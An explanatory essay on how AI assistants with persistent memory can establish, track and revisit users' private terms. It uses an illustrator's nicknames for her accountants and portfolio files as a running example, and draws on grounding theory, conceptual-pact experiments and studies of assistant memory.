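# How assistants with persistent memory should establish and revisit shared meanings with users

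## What a shared term is, and what assistants remember

A shared term is a word or phrase that two partners both take to mean a particular thing, often not its dictionary meaning. People who talk to each other often develop such terms, as when an office has its own name for the client who always pays late. Users can now share terms with AI assistants too, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have persistent memory, which means they carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Someone who explained a phrase in March may reasonably expect to use it in June without explaining it again.

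Imagine Dana, a freelance illustrator who uses an assistant for her emails, invoices and portfolio. She calls her two accountants "the boys", though she also has sons, and she calls the 12-page version of her portfolio "the short deck". Neither phrase looks like jargon. A stranger who read "remind the boys about Thursday" would think she meant her sons and see no reason to doubt it.

### Common ground and grounding

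The standard account of how two people come to rely on such phrases comes from psychology. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, which are the things partners know and take each other to know. In its example of a private term, a man called Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet. He and his listener, Barbara, have to reach the mutual belief that he means his feet. Even if Barbara guesses correctly, Alan still needs some reason to think that she has understood.

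Grounding is how they get there. Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete only when both phases are. In one recorded conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and the speaker says "yeah" before she answers "no". On this account, the speaker had not managed to ask his question when he first uttered it, because she had missed the last few words.

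Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because people who looked only for complaints would accept a great deal with little reason to. The three common kinds of evidence they describe are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a relevant next turn. The last matters most with an assistant, because it takes no extra words. For example, Dana writes "tell the boys the March invoices are ready", and the assistant drafts an email to her accountants. The draft shows how the assistant interpreted "the boys". If Dana reads it and sends it unchanged, she has accepted that interpretation without either side having to explain it.

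How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan say they must understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, which people don't do with gossip. Likewise, the assistant can be less certain who "the boys" are when Dana wants a joke for their birthday card than when she wants it to send them her tax return.

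Under Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, partners also try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. This replaces an older principle that told each speaker to prepare an utterance good enough for the listener to understand at once. A rough phrase and a quick check can take the pair less work than a perfect description. For example, one person who had to identify an abstract figure called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone, and left the partner to decide whether that was good enough.

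The principle of least collaborative effort can support either asking what a term means or guessing. "The boys" saves Dana a few words each time she types it. If the assistant asks what she means every time, she loses that saving and has an extra message to write. If it guesses wrong, she has to notice the mistake, explain it and wait for a new draft. A designer applying the principle has to count the effort in both cases, including the work Dana does after the assistant has finished.

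The effort of reaching a shared understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a nod takes almost no effort. Clark and Brennan point out that even "okay" takes more effort in typed conversation, because the typist cannot time it well and may interrupt. Dana cannot nod at an assistant, and few people would bother to type "yes, you understood me", so acceptance in a chat often stays implicit. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals that the assistant made in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Users accepted 41.3% of them only implicitly. Another 24.3% got no uptake, meaning there was no evidence that the user had accepted them. One advantage of typed chat over speech is that the words stay on the screen, where either party can go back to them.

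*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applies the same theory to people working with AI. In its account, the speaker should check for understanding and the listener should signal it. An assistant takes both roles, so it has both duties.

### Three forms of memory

An understanding that Dana and the assistant reach on Monday is useful on Friday only if some trace of it remains. Assistants in 2026 keep these traces in three forms, and the big products combine them.

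**Users can read saved entries.** Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves topics during a chat, either unprompted or when the user tells it to "remember this". The user can open, change or delete each topic. ChatGPT has a similar list of saved memories, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now describes as the legacy experience. Gemini users can type entries into the settings, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests lines such as "Remember that I don't own a car".

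A good memory entry for Dana would be "Dana calls her two accountants 'the boys'." The entry "Dana has two accountants" would also be true, but worse, because it leaves out the phrase and so wouldn't help the assistant when she next writes "the boys".

**Some assistants write summaries in the background** instead of saving individual remarks. ChatGPT does this through a process OpenAI calls "dreaming", which builds a general picture of the user from many chats and revises it over time (OpenAI, *Dreaming*). A much stronger version began to reach users on 4 June 2026, according to an article published that day, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, is also a summary, refreshed every 24 hours. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*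 reported in November 2026 that users can view and change Gemini's memory summary.

A summary of Dana might say that she is an illustrator with sons, that two accountants handle her books, and that she is preparing her portfolio for publishers. It would mention all the people but may well leave out the phrase "the boys". Dana could not be sure by reading the summary, because OpenAI warns that the summary page is a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user who had relied on the old entries as "a lightweight configuration layer" called the change "really disruptive". Someone who wants a phrase to have exactly one meaning also wants memory to work this way, with the phrase stored as a setting.

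**Search of past chats.** On paid plans, Claude can search earlier conversations, and it links to any chat it draws on. ChatGPT and Gemini can also refer to past chats. Google turned this feature on by default when it brought it to Britain in April 2026 (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*).

Search usefully returns Dana's own words, such as the message in which she first explained who "the boys" were. But it would also return any message in which the phrase meant her sons, and the assistant would have to work out again which passage applied. ChatGPT searches the history only when OpenAI's system predicts that earlier context is likely to help. An odd codename might prompt a search, but "the boys" might not, because it looks like a phrase any reader already understands.

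One experiment gives a rough idea of what each form loses. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about recorded dialogues. Most of the questions identify a thing by its relation to something else, such as the sofa in the room with the television. They gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, either the whole dialogue, a summary or a few retrieved excerpts. One set of dialogues had two players describe rooms in order to find each other. For questions there that identified a thing by its place, an AI judge marked 38% of answers correct with the whole dialogue, 26% with the summary, and 16% or 6% with excerpts, depending on the search method. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of relations between things. The ranking may not hold for current assistants, which run on far stronger models, and even in this experiment excerpts did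 slightly better than the whole dialogue on questions about information that a speaker had only implied. The weakness is still relevant to Dana, because understanding "the boys" depends on relating the phrase to the two particular people she means when she says it.

### Storing takes one party, sharing takes two

An assistant can write all three kinds of record without the user's help, and usually does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users, and found no user request to remember anything in 96% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) put the share above 95% in a larger sample of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some requests phrased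 differently, but it would take a very large number of those to change the overall result.

Automatic saving is not a fault in itself, since few people want to dictate what an assistant records about them and the entries are mostly faithful. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% rested directly on what the user had written. But a faithful record of what Dana wrote doesn't mean that she and the assistant agree on what she meant. Condensing can also change the content. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms from health conversations into lasting diagnoses.

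Assistants can also easily lose the framing of a remark. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a pretend stock portfolio with an assistant and making clear at the time that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, during planning for real investments, the assistant brought up one of the pretend stocks and reported its gain, having remembered the stock but not that the portfolio was only for fun.

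Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of loss. In their scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches from now on. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on to something else in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it unprompted only if the user agreed. The researchers also examined the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal, they stored it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

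Keeping the full history did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave it to four models, none acted correctly in both versions more than 14% of the time. These were smaller, cheaper models working on invented histories, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. The stored records are harder to dismiss, because a person or model who later reads "confirmed" in one has no reason to doubt it.

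With "the boys", the roles are reversed. Dana brings the term, and the assistant has to show that it has understood. In either case, the record can lose whether the other party ever accepted the reading. Suppose the assistant suggests calling her full portfolio "the long deck", and Dana, busy with something else, does not respond. If memory stores the name but not her lack of response, the assistant will use "the long deck" a month later as though she had agreed to it.

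Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects to companies selling memory as being known the way a friend knows you. Friends forget things and get them wrong, but they also check in. A log is kept without checking in, and it records a system's interpretation of what the user meant more than what the user said.

So an assistant and a user can lack common ground in two ways. The assistant may have stored an interpretation of "the boys" that Dana has never seen. Or Dana may have explained the phrase, received a sensible reply and concluded that the matter was settled, although the assistant saved nothing. Psychologists use the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary, revisable agreement between particular partners on how to describe something, so a memory entry that only one side knows about is at best part of a pact.

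### Four possible responses

When Dana next writes "the boys", the assistant can do one of four things.

It can *assume*. It takes the phrase to mean the accountants, writes the email and does not comment on the phrase.

The assistant can *confirm* its reading of the term by showing it to Dana. The lightest way is a stated assumption, where the assistant says how it has read the term and carries on unless she objects. OpenAI's demonstration of dreaming contains one. A user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the reply begins by naming the camera, the housing and the flashes that ChatGPT took the phrase to cover. OpenAI presents this as a feat of recall, but it also lets the user point out that the camera is wrong before spending any money.

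It can *ask* a clarifying question, such as whether she means her accountants or her sons, and wait for the answer.

Or it can *challenge* her use of the term, because something does not fit. Dana uploads a 20-page file and calls it the short deck. The assistant has a record that the short deck is 12 pages, so it points out the difference. She may have picked the wrong file, or the short deck may have grown since they last discussed it.

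## How two people come to share a term

Most of the evidence on how shared terms form comes from reference games, in which one partner, the director, describes pictures so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out, usually over several rounds. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the best-known version with eight pairs of students. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with cards showing the same 12 tangrams, black figures built from seven simple shapes and with no obvious names. The director had to get the matcher to lay out the cards in a particular order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures, in about 25 minutes.

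Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 by the sixth. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

### From description to name

The process starts with a proposal. In the first round, directors described what each figure looked like rather than talking as if it had a name. They often marked a description as provisional with a hedge such as "sort of" or "kind of". Hedges appeared in 42% of their comparisons to something familiar.

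The matcher can then accept the proposal, amend it or reject it. Saying "okay" was often enough to accept. Matchers amended a proposal by asking a question, such as "kind of standing up?", which the director could confirm. In one rejection, the director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", and the director agreed and used the matcher's version in the next round. Matchers asked directors to confirm an addition on 37% of first-round placements and replaced the description on 10%. By the sixth round these figures were 2% and zero.

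Once a description has worked, the director reuses it, and "a person" becomes "the person". The change shows that the director now expects the matcher to know which figure it is. But people also use "the" for things that never needed negotiating. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tried the task with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" straight away. So when Dana writes "the boys", the assistant can infer that she expects it to know who they are, but not whether she is relying on an earlier explanation or on the ordinary meaning.

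Finally, the phrase gets shorter. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the tangram task with 83 pairs who typed to each other in a chat box, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Directors tended to drop whole phrases at once, and the words they kept were usually ones they had used for only one figure at the start. They also shortened a description more after the matcher picked the right figure than after a mistake. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* found, in a 2025 experiment with 151 pairs, that partners improved more on pictures they met repeatedly than on control pictures, so general practice at the task cannot explain all of the gain.

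Dana's phrase could have developed in the same way. She might first have written "email my two accountants, the boys as I call them", then "email the boys at the accountancy firm", and by the third message just "email the boys". Each cut would have been reasonable, because the previous email had gone to the right people. But an assistant that had only the last message would need the words she cut.

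### Keeping a term that is no longer needed

Shortening alone doesn't prove that two people have agreed on anything, because they may just be using the fewest words that identify the object. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, tested this explanation with cases where the shortest adequate word differed from the one a pair had been using.

Their pairs matched cards showing everyday objects. The first set contained only one shoe, so "shoe" was enough to identify it. The next set contained other shoes as well, so directors needed a more specific term, such as "pennyloafer". When the original set came back, the shorter and more common word "shoe" would have been enough again.

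Directors kept the needlessly specific term 52% of the time. *Lexical entrainment in spontaneous dialog* (Brennan, 1996) gives a range of 46% to 52% across two experiments, under a test of sameness so strict that "the big red dog with the tongue" did not count as the same term as "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out". The partners referred to about 11 other things on average between mentions of an object, so directors were doing more than echoing the last words they had heard.

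Brennan and Clark call this reuse of the same words lexical entrainment. They explain it by a conceptual pact, in which two partners agree, for the time being, to treat the card as a particular type of shoe and show their agreement by saying "pennyloafer". The agreement is with a particular person. In a third experiment, directors were more likely to drop such terms when they got a new partner.

Directors from different pairs chose the same term for an object only 10% of the time, compared with 56% within a pair. An assistant therefore has to learn Dana's terms from Dana, because it cannot work them out from what most people say.

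Pacts also strengthened with use. Directors kept the specific term 69% of the time if they had used it in four earlier rounds, compared with 35% if they had used it in one. The share of references with a hedge fell from 26% to 2% over four rounds.

Agreeing on a single term can take several turns. In one exchange, a director called the shoe "a docksider", a kind of boat shoe. The matcher did not know the word and asked whether it was a kind of dog. The director explained that it was a leather shoe, "kinda preppy pennyloafer", and the matcher said "got it". From then on the pair used "pennyloafer", a word that had come up only in the explanation. Someone who saw only the later rounds would not know that the director had first tried "docksider".

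Brennan and Clark found that which partner had proposed a term made no difference to its later use. *Capturing egocentric biases in reference reuse during collaborative dialogue* qualifies this with two experiments in which people were more likely to reuse terms they had proposed themselves, and terms that a partner had accepted by repeating them word for word. Either partner can start a pact, but people seem to favour their own words. If Dana says "the boys" and the assistant suggests "your finance team", she will probably go on saying "the boys".

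The word "pact" can suggest a more definite agreement than people usually make. Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen point out in *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts* that partners sometimes say things like "let's call this one the cyclist", but more often a term emerges as they keep some descriptions and drop others. One of their directors first described a figure in four ways, including "riding a bike" and "lying in bed". By the third round only "riding a bike" was left, and in the fourth it became "cyclist".

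Their experiments also give a reason not to read too much into repeated words. Some pairs got new cards in every round, so they could not settle on a name for any particular figure. Their vocabulary still became less varied, probably because all the figures looked like people and the partners had got used to describing heads and arms. But they went on saying "a person" where other pairs had switched to "the". Likewise, if Dana calls every presentation a "deck", the assistant learns something about her vocabulary, but not which file is "the short deck".

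### What counts as uptake

When Dana introduces a term, such as "the boys", the assistant needs evidence that it has understood what she meant. When the assistant suggests a term, such as "the long deck", it needs evidence that Dana has taken it up.

**Explicit agreement** is the clearest evidence. If the assistant writes "I've addressed this to your accountants" and Dana replies "yes, that's who I mean by the boys", her reply ties the phrase to the people. "Yes, thanks" is weaker evidence, because she may be thanking the assistant for the email without having thought about the phrase.

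**Correct later use** can be nearly as good, and it takes no extra effort from Dana. It is most informative when a wrong reading would make it sound odd. Suppose she next writes "ask the boys if I can claim the new tablet as an expense". The request makes sense if the boys are her accountants, but very little if they are her sons. A request to "ask the boys if Thursday works" would fit either reading, so it adds almost no evidence.

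Dana shows that she knows what "the long deck" refers to by using the name for the right file, as when she uploads her full portfolio and writes "here's the long deck with the new covers".

People can also understand a term without adopting it. One director in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study referred to a figure as "your monk and my machine-gun" because the pair had never agreed on how to see it. Both partners could still find the card. Dana might know what the assistant means by "the long deck" and still call it "my portfolio". The assistant should then treat "the long deck" as a name she understands, but use her term instead.

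**Unhedged use** shows that the speaker no longer regards a term as provisional. If Dana moves from "the short deck, if that makes sense" to "the short deck", she probably thinks the assistant has understood. If she keeps hedging, something may be unsettled. In *The influence of conceptual (mis)match on collaborative referring in dialogue*, Knutsen and Le Bigot asked both members of 26 pairs to write down separately, before they talked, what each tangram looked like. The partners had seen the same thing in only 29% of the cases analysed. Where they had seen different things, the directors, who described the tangrams to their partners, hedged more throughout the task and were less likely to reuse a first-round term in the second round.

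The absence of a hedge is harder to interpret with a phrase like "the boys". Dana has used the phrase for years with other people and may never have thought of it as a proposal. Her confidence shows that she thinks it is clear, but the assistant may still have the wrong people in mind.

**Silence** is the weakest of these signs. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs do count letting the conversation continue as acceptance, and conversation would be tedious if every phrase needed explicit confirmation. But they also point out that objecting may offend the speaker by implying that the phrase was inadequate, may make the listener look foolish for not understanding it, and takes extra turns. This encourages people to put up with some uncertainty, or even to pretend to understand.

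Dana is unlikely to worry about offending an assistant, but she still has reasons to save effort. She may also have missed "the long deck" if it appeared in the fourth paragraph of a reply about invoices.

In the first round of the chat experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, a matcher's silence was not a reliable sign of understanding. Matchers who wrote nothing picked the wrong figure 23% of the time, compared with 20% for those who wrote something. This difference is small enough to be chance, although matchers may have been more likely to write when the figure was difficult. The director could tell whether the matcher had understood from the figure the matcher clicked on. Similarly, Dana can tell from a draft email addressed to the accountants whether the assistant has understood her, but "Understood, I'll let the boys know" gives her nothing to check.

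### Why one use is not four

If Dana has used "the boys" once for her accountants, the assistant has some evidence of a shared term. The evidence is much better if she has used it four times and each time sent an email that went to the accountants. An assistant that records both cases as "Dana calls her accountants 'the boys'" loses the difference in evidence.

Brennan and Clark's figures of 35% and 69% support treating the two cases differently, but they measure how often a speaker sticks to a term when a simpler one would do, not how likely a listener is to be right. After one use, Dana may not have settled on the phrase, and next time she may write "my accountants". The figures also don't establish a threshold, because the experiment tested only one round and four rounds.

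Repetition helps only if the uses give separate evidence. If the assistant misread "the boys" as Dana's sons in a note she never opened, then repeated the mistake in three more notes, it would have four consistent uses of that reading but no sign that Dana had accepted it. The assistant should count only the occasions when Dana could see its reading and had some reason to correct it.

An assistant should be even more careful when Dana repeats a word that it introduced. Brennan describes two experiments in which people questioned what they thought was a computer system, while a person controlled the replies. A user might ask what college someone attended, and the system would answer with the name of her "school". Although the system had plainly understood the users' word, they switched to its word 37% of the time with typed text and 58% of the time with speech. One proposed explanation is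 that they expected the system to be inflexible and wanted to avoid errors. People have less reason to expect that of assistants in 2026, but some habits may remain. If Dana starts saying "the long deck" because she thinks the assistant needs to hear it, she understands the name but may not want it.

Asking about the word had a much stronger effect. When the system first asked "by college, do you mean school?", 94% of users switched in the text version and 88% in the spoken one. They seem to have taken the question as a correction. If an assistant asks Dana "By 'the boys', do you mean your accountants?", she may say yes and write "my accountants" from then on, because she thinks her own phrase caused a problem. The assistant can make this less likely by using her phrase in its next reply, for example "I've drafted the email to the boys", with the accountants' addresses at the top.

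### What the laboratory leaves out

In a reference game, the partners know that the answer is one of the pictures in front of them. A matcher who hears "the ice skater" has at most 12 to choose from and can compare them all. The assistant has no such set. If it knows about Dana's accountants but not her sons, it will find only one candidate for "the boys" and have no reason to doubt it.

The experimenters also told people when they had made a mistake. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs learned after each round which cards were in the wrong position, and in the chat version both partners saw the correct answer after every choice. That feedback helped them settle on terms that worked. Nobody checks Dana's emails this way. If the assistant misreads a term but still writes a plausible draft, both it and Dana may assume the reading was right and keep relying on it.

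Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's sessions were also short. The students finished in less than half an hour, so the results cannot show whether "the ice skater" would have meant anything to them three months later. Brennan suggested in 1996 that a dialogue system should record the terms it had used with each person and reuse them when that person started a new conversation. She also warned that methods based on human conversation might fail with computers. Assistants now have the kind of record she proposed, but these experiments do not show how long its terms remain reliable.

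Finally, a shorter name saves effort for both partners in a spoken game, since one has to say each word and the other has to listen. An assistant can write "your two accountants" as easily as "the boys", so nearly all the effort saved is Dana's, in typing her messages and reading the replies. The assistant can therefore be more explicit when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, as long as it adds only a few words. Before it sends her tax return, it can write "to the boys (your accountants)", which gives Dana two more words to read and a chance to stop it if it has misunderstood.

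## Which partner and which setting a term belongs to

Dana can follow an email that says either "the boys" or "your accountants", but most other readers need "your accountants". Brennan and Clark's third experiment tested whether speakers keep using a needlessly specific term, such as "pennyloafer", when their partner changes. Speakers kept the old term 48% of the time with the same partner and 18% with a new one.

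Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found a similar adjustment in 1992. Their speakers shortened their descriptions to brief labels over six rounds, then returned to long descriptions when a new listener arrived. In both studies, speakers seem to have realised that a newcomer would not know the short name. The 18% may include directors who simply thought "pennyloafer" was a good word for the shoe.

Listeners also connect a term with the person who agreed to it. In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003), people had to find objects for a speaker who was working with the experimenters, and the two settled on names such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a newcomer used the old name or a different one, such as "the silver pipe". Listeners responded equally quickly to the old name from either speaker. When the familiar speaker switched to a new name, listeners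 took about 286 milliseconds longer to find the object than when the newcomer used it.

A listener who has agreed with someone to call an object "the shiny cylinder" expects that person to use a different name only for a different object. A newcomer made no such agreement, so the listener isn't surprised when the newcomer uses another name. Dana would not notice a quarter-second delay, but the same expectation could mislead her. If an assistant has written "the boys" for three months and then switches to "your accountants", she may wonder whether it means somebody else.

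### Tracking the partner or remembering the word

Psychologists disagree about how people manage this. One side thinks people track what each partner knows. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* traces this view to Clark and Marshall, who proposed in 1981 that people keep "reference diaries". A diary entry records that the speaker, the listener and the object were openly present together. This lets people judge what knowledge they share without working through an endless chain of "she knows that I know that she knows".

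The other side thinks that ordinary memory explains most of how people adapt their terms to a partner. Horton and Gerrig argued in 2005 that a partner acts as a retrieval cue. Meeting Dana reminds you of things you have discussed with her, and she usually knows about those things too, so you don't have to reason about what she knows. Barr and Keysar had gone further in 2002. Their listeners found an object about 1,500 milliseconds faster when they had already heard a name for it. Whether they had heard that name from the current speaker or from someone else made a difference of only 50 milliseconds, small enough to be due to chance.

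In *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, Kronmüller and Barr (2015) combined data from ten experiments that tracked listeners' eye movements. They found three separate effects, although not every experiment could test all of them.

| What helped listeners find the object | When the benefit appeared | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing an established name instead of a new one | Reliable by 400 ms | Still growing when measurement ended at about 1,500 ms |
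| Hearing an established name from the person who had established it | Rose from 200 ms and peaked at 450 ms | No longer reliable by 700 ms |
| Hearing a new name from someone who had not established the old one | Reliable by 800 ms | Until measurement ended |

The first effect was the largest, and every experiment that could test for it found it. To work out how much of it depended on the partner, Kronmüller and Barr compared the benefit of keeping an established name when the speaker was the same with the benefit when the speaker was different:

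index = 2 × same ÷ (same + different) − 1

The index is 0 if the benefit is equal for both speakers, and 1 if it exists only with the original speaker. For example, a benefit of 30 points with the original speaker and 10 with another would give 0.5. The average across the experiments was 0.55, and it varied between 0.44 and 0.67 during a response. So roughly half of the effect depended on who was speaking, and the rest came from having heard the name at all. In a related study by Matthews and colleagues, children aged three to five often protested aloud when an adult gave something a new name, even if that adult had never used the old one.

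Kronmüller and Barr think memory best explains the brief early effect. It did not weaken when listeners also had to remember a string of digits, a task that should have interfered with any effortful reasoning about the speaker. The late effect did weaken, which suggests that listeners were working out what the speaker knew.

An experiment with quotations also supports the memory account. People recognised who a name referred to faster when they heard it in the voice of a friend who knew that person. The advantage was no smaller when the friend was quoting a stranger. If listeners had been tracking who knew whom, the quotation should have reduced the advantage.

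Brennan and Hanna (2009) defend the partner-tracking view in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialog*. They reanalysed Metzing and Brennan's data and found an effect of the partner between 600 and 900 milliseconds, earlier than in experiments with recorded voices. They argue that people can't properly establish common ground with a recording. Kronmüller and Barr point out that even in this live experiment, an effect that did not depend on the partner came first. In *The Influence of Partner-Specific Memory Associations on Picture Naming*, Brown-Schmidt and Horton (2014) could not reproduce an earlier result that had supported the retrieval-cue idea, though they still think memory shapes how people manage common ground.

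A designer does not have to settle this dispute, because both sides expect people to do better with a familiar term from a familiar partner. But the quotation experiment is a useful warning about quoted text. Suppose Dana calls two accountants "the boys", and she pastes in an email from her mother that says "I'll collect the boys at four". Her mother almost certainly means Dana's sons, but an assistant that looks up every phrase under the account holder's name would think she meant the accountants.

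### Labels without a memory of agreeing

Research on amnesia suggests that people can learn a term without reliably keeping track of the fact that they share it. Duff and colleagues studied four people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events. Each directed a familiar partner, such as a spouse, through the tangram task. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports that they developed short labels as quickly as healthy people. The researchers also checked how well they retained what they had learned after 30 minutes and after six months.

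People with amnesia were less good at marking the labels as shared. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, they often used "a" when referring to an object they had already discussed, where healthy speakers used "the". *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* takes this as a sign that they were not explicitly aware of sharing the knowledge.

Four patients are too few to be conclusive, and the pattern does not always hold. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* lists two studies in which people with amnesia differed from healthy speakers on both kinds of measure. But the original result shows that a label can work well for two people even when one of them has little memory of how they arrived at it.

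An assistant's memory can have a similar gap. The entry "the boys = the accountants" records what the phrase means but not who uses it. This does no harm while Dana is the only person using the account, but it becomes a problem when her husband borrows it, because nothing in the entry limits that meaning to her.

### What else the term covers

A term can also spread to things that the partners have never discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, asked both members of 151 pairs to describe 20 tangrams separately. The pairs then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, some of which looked like the first set. When they described the original 20 again, their descriptions were more alike than before, even though they had never discussed those figures together. If a pair had settled on "man" for one figure, both partners might now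 see a man in a similar one.

The change was small, at 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The more a new figure resembled one the pair had discussed, the more its description tended to resemble the one from the game. Evidence was mixed on whether discussing a figure repeatedly strengthened the effect. The estimated difference was not statistically significant, but a second test, which compared how well the data fitted each possibility, strongly favoured a difference.

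If Dana makes another 12-page portfolio for a children's publisher, she may call that "the short deck" too, because the name describes a type of document. "The boys" is less likely to spread to new uses, because it refers to two particular people. If she hires a third accountant, the assistant can't tell from the old entry whether "the boys" includes the new accountant.

What a term covers also depends on the distinctions people needed when they first used it. In *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021), pairs used invented words to name eight objects. Pairs that always had to tell apart very similar objects, such as blue squares in two shades, most often ended up with eight words, one for each object. Pairs that never had to do this most often ended up with four words, each covering two objects.

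Dana may have started saying "the short deck" when she had only two portfolios and "short" was enough to tell them apart. If she now has three, at 8, 12 and 30 pages, the assistant should not assume that "the short deck" still means the 12-page file.

### Combining one person's meaning with everyone else's

An assistant knows how people generally use "the boys" and how Dana has used it. In the same work, Hawkins and colleagues set out a model of how someone could combine the two. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which means that it has beliefs at more than one level and updates them from evidence. The upper level holds beliefs about how people in general use words, including how much they differ from one another. The lower level holds beliefs about a particular partner. In symbols:

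P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

Θ stands for how people in general use words, φ for what this partner means by them, and D for what has happened in conversations with this partner. The last two terms on the right give the starting assumption that Dana probably talks like other people. P(D | φ) is the probability of what she has said if she uses words in a particular way. Her messages are unlikely to make sense if "the boys" are her sons and likely to if they are her accountants, so the evidence moves the estimate towards the accountants.

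This keeps the assistant from assuming that everyone who says "boys" means their accountants, as Dana does, which it would do if it pooled all its evidence. It also lets the assistant learn that a whole office uses the same name for a file, which it would never discover if it started from scratch with each user.

Hawkins and colleagues compared these possibilities in a chat experiment with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a tangram game with the other three members in turn. Descriptions got shorter as people played with the same partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the opening descriptions were shorter with each new partner. Members of a group also came to use the same words, even when they were not currently playing together. Practice could explain the shorter openings, but not why different groups settled on different names.

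A simplified example shows how the levels combine. Suppose the assistant knows that Dana has two sons and two accountants. Most people would mean their sons by "the boys", so the assistant starts with a 0.2 probability that she means the accountants. She then uses the phrase four times, each time clearly meaning the accountants.

The new estimate depends on how firmly the assistant holds its starting belief. A Beta distribution is a standard way to express this. Beta(2, 8) works as though the assistant had already seen two uses for the accountants and eight for the sons. Beta(0.2, 0.8) has the same starting estimate of 0.2, but carries only a tenth of the weight. In both cases:

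estimate = (first number + uses for the accountants) ÷ (sum of both numbers + all uses)

After four uses, the strong prior gives (2 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4) = 0.43, and the weak prior gives (0.2 + 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.84.

| Clear uses for the accountants | Strong prior, Beta(2, 8) | Weak prior, Beta(0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

With the strong prior, the assistant would still guess that "the boys" meant her sons after she had clearly used it four times to mean something else. That would be sensible for a word like "invoice", which nearly everyone uses the same way, so a few odd uses are probably slips. The weak prior is more accurate for nicknames like "the boys", because people differ a lot in what they call things but tend to be consistent with a given partner, as Brennan and Clark's pairs were.

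The calculation leaves out some things an assistant should consider. If Dana explains the phrase outright, that should count for far more than one more use of it. The topic also matters, because a message about tax makes the accountants more likely and one about football practice makes them less likely. An estimate of 0.84 still leaves about a one in six chance of being wrong, which is too high for sending a tax return.

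### Who wrote it, who will read it and what it is about

**Letters to outsiders should not use Dana's private terms.** If she asks the assistant to tell a publisher that "the boys will send the invoice", it should write "my accountants will send the invoice". *What's in a Name?* makes the general point that a speaker using a proper name needs to know that the listener is aware of the person and knows them by that name.

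By this test, the assistant should be careful even when it writes to the accountants. They may not know that Dana calls them "the boys", and might not like learning it from an email. The assistant should use the phrase with them only if Dana has done so herself or asks for it. A plain description is unlikely to confuse anyone, since listeners in Metzing and Brennan's study had no trouble when a newcomer used a different name.

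**A term belongs to a person, and several people may use one account.** If Dana's husband opens the assistant on the family tablet and types "what time do the boys finish on Thursday?", he probably means their sons. Dana's four uses of "the boys" are evidence of what she means by it, and they should barely change the assistant's estimate of what he means.

The assistant may not know who is typing. A different writing style or an unexpected topic may suggest that it's someone else, but people also write differently when they are tired or in a hurry. When the assistant can't tell, it should rely less on private meanings and show how it interpreted the message, for example by replying "School finishes at 3:15 for both of your sons". Separate profiles would solve more of the problem than guessing.

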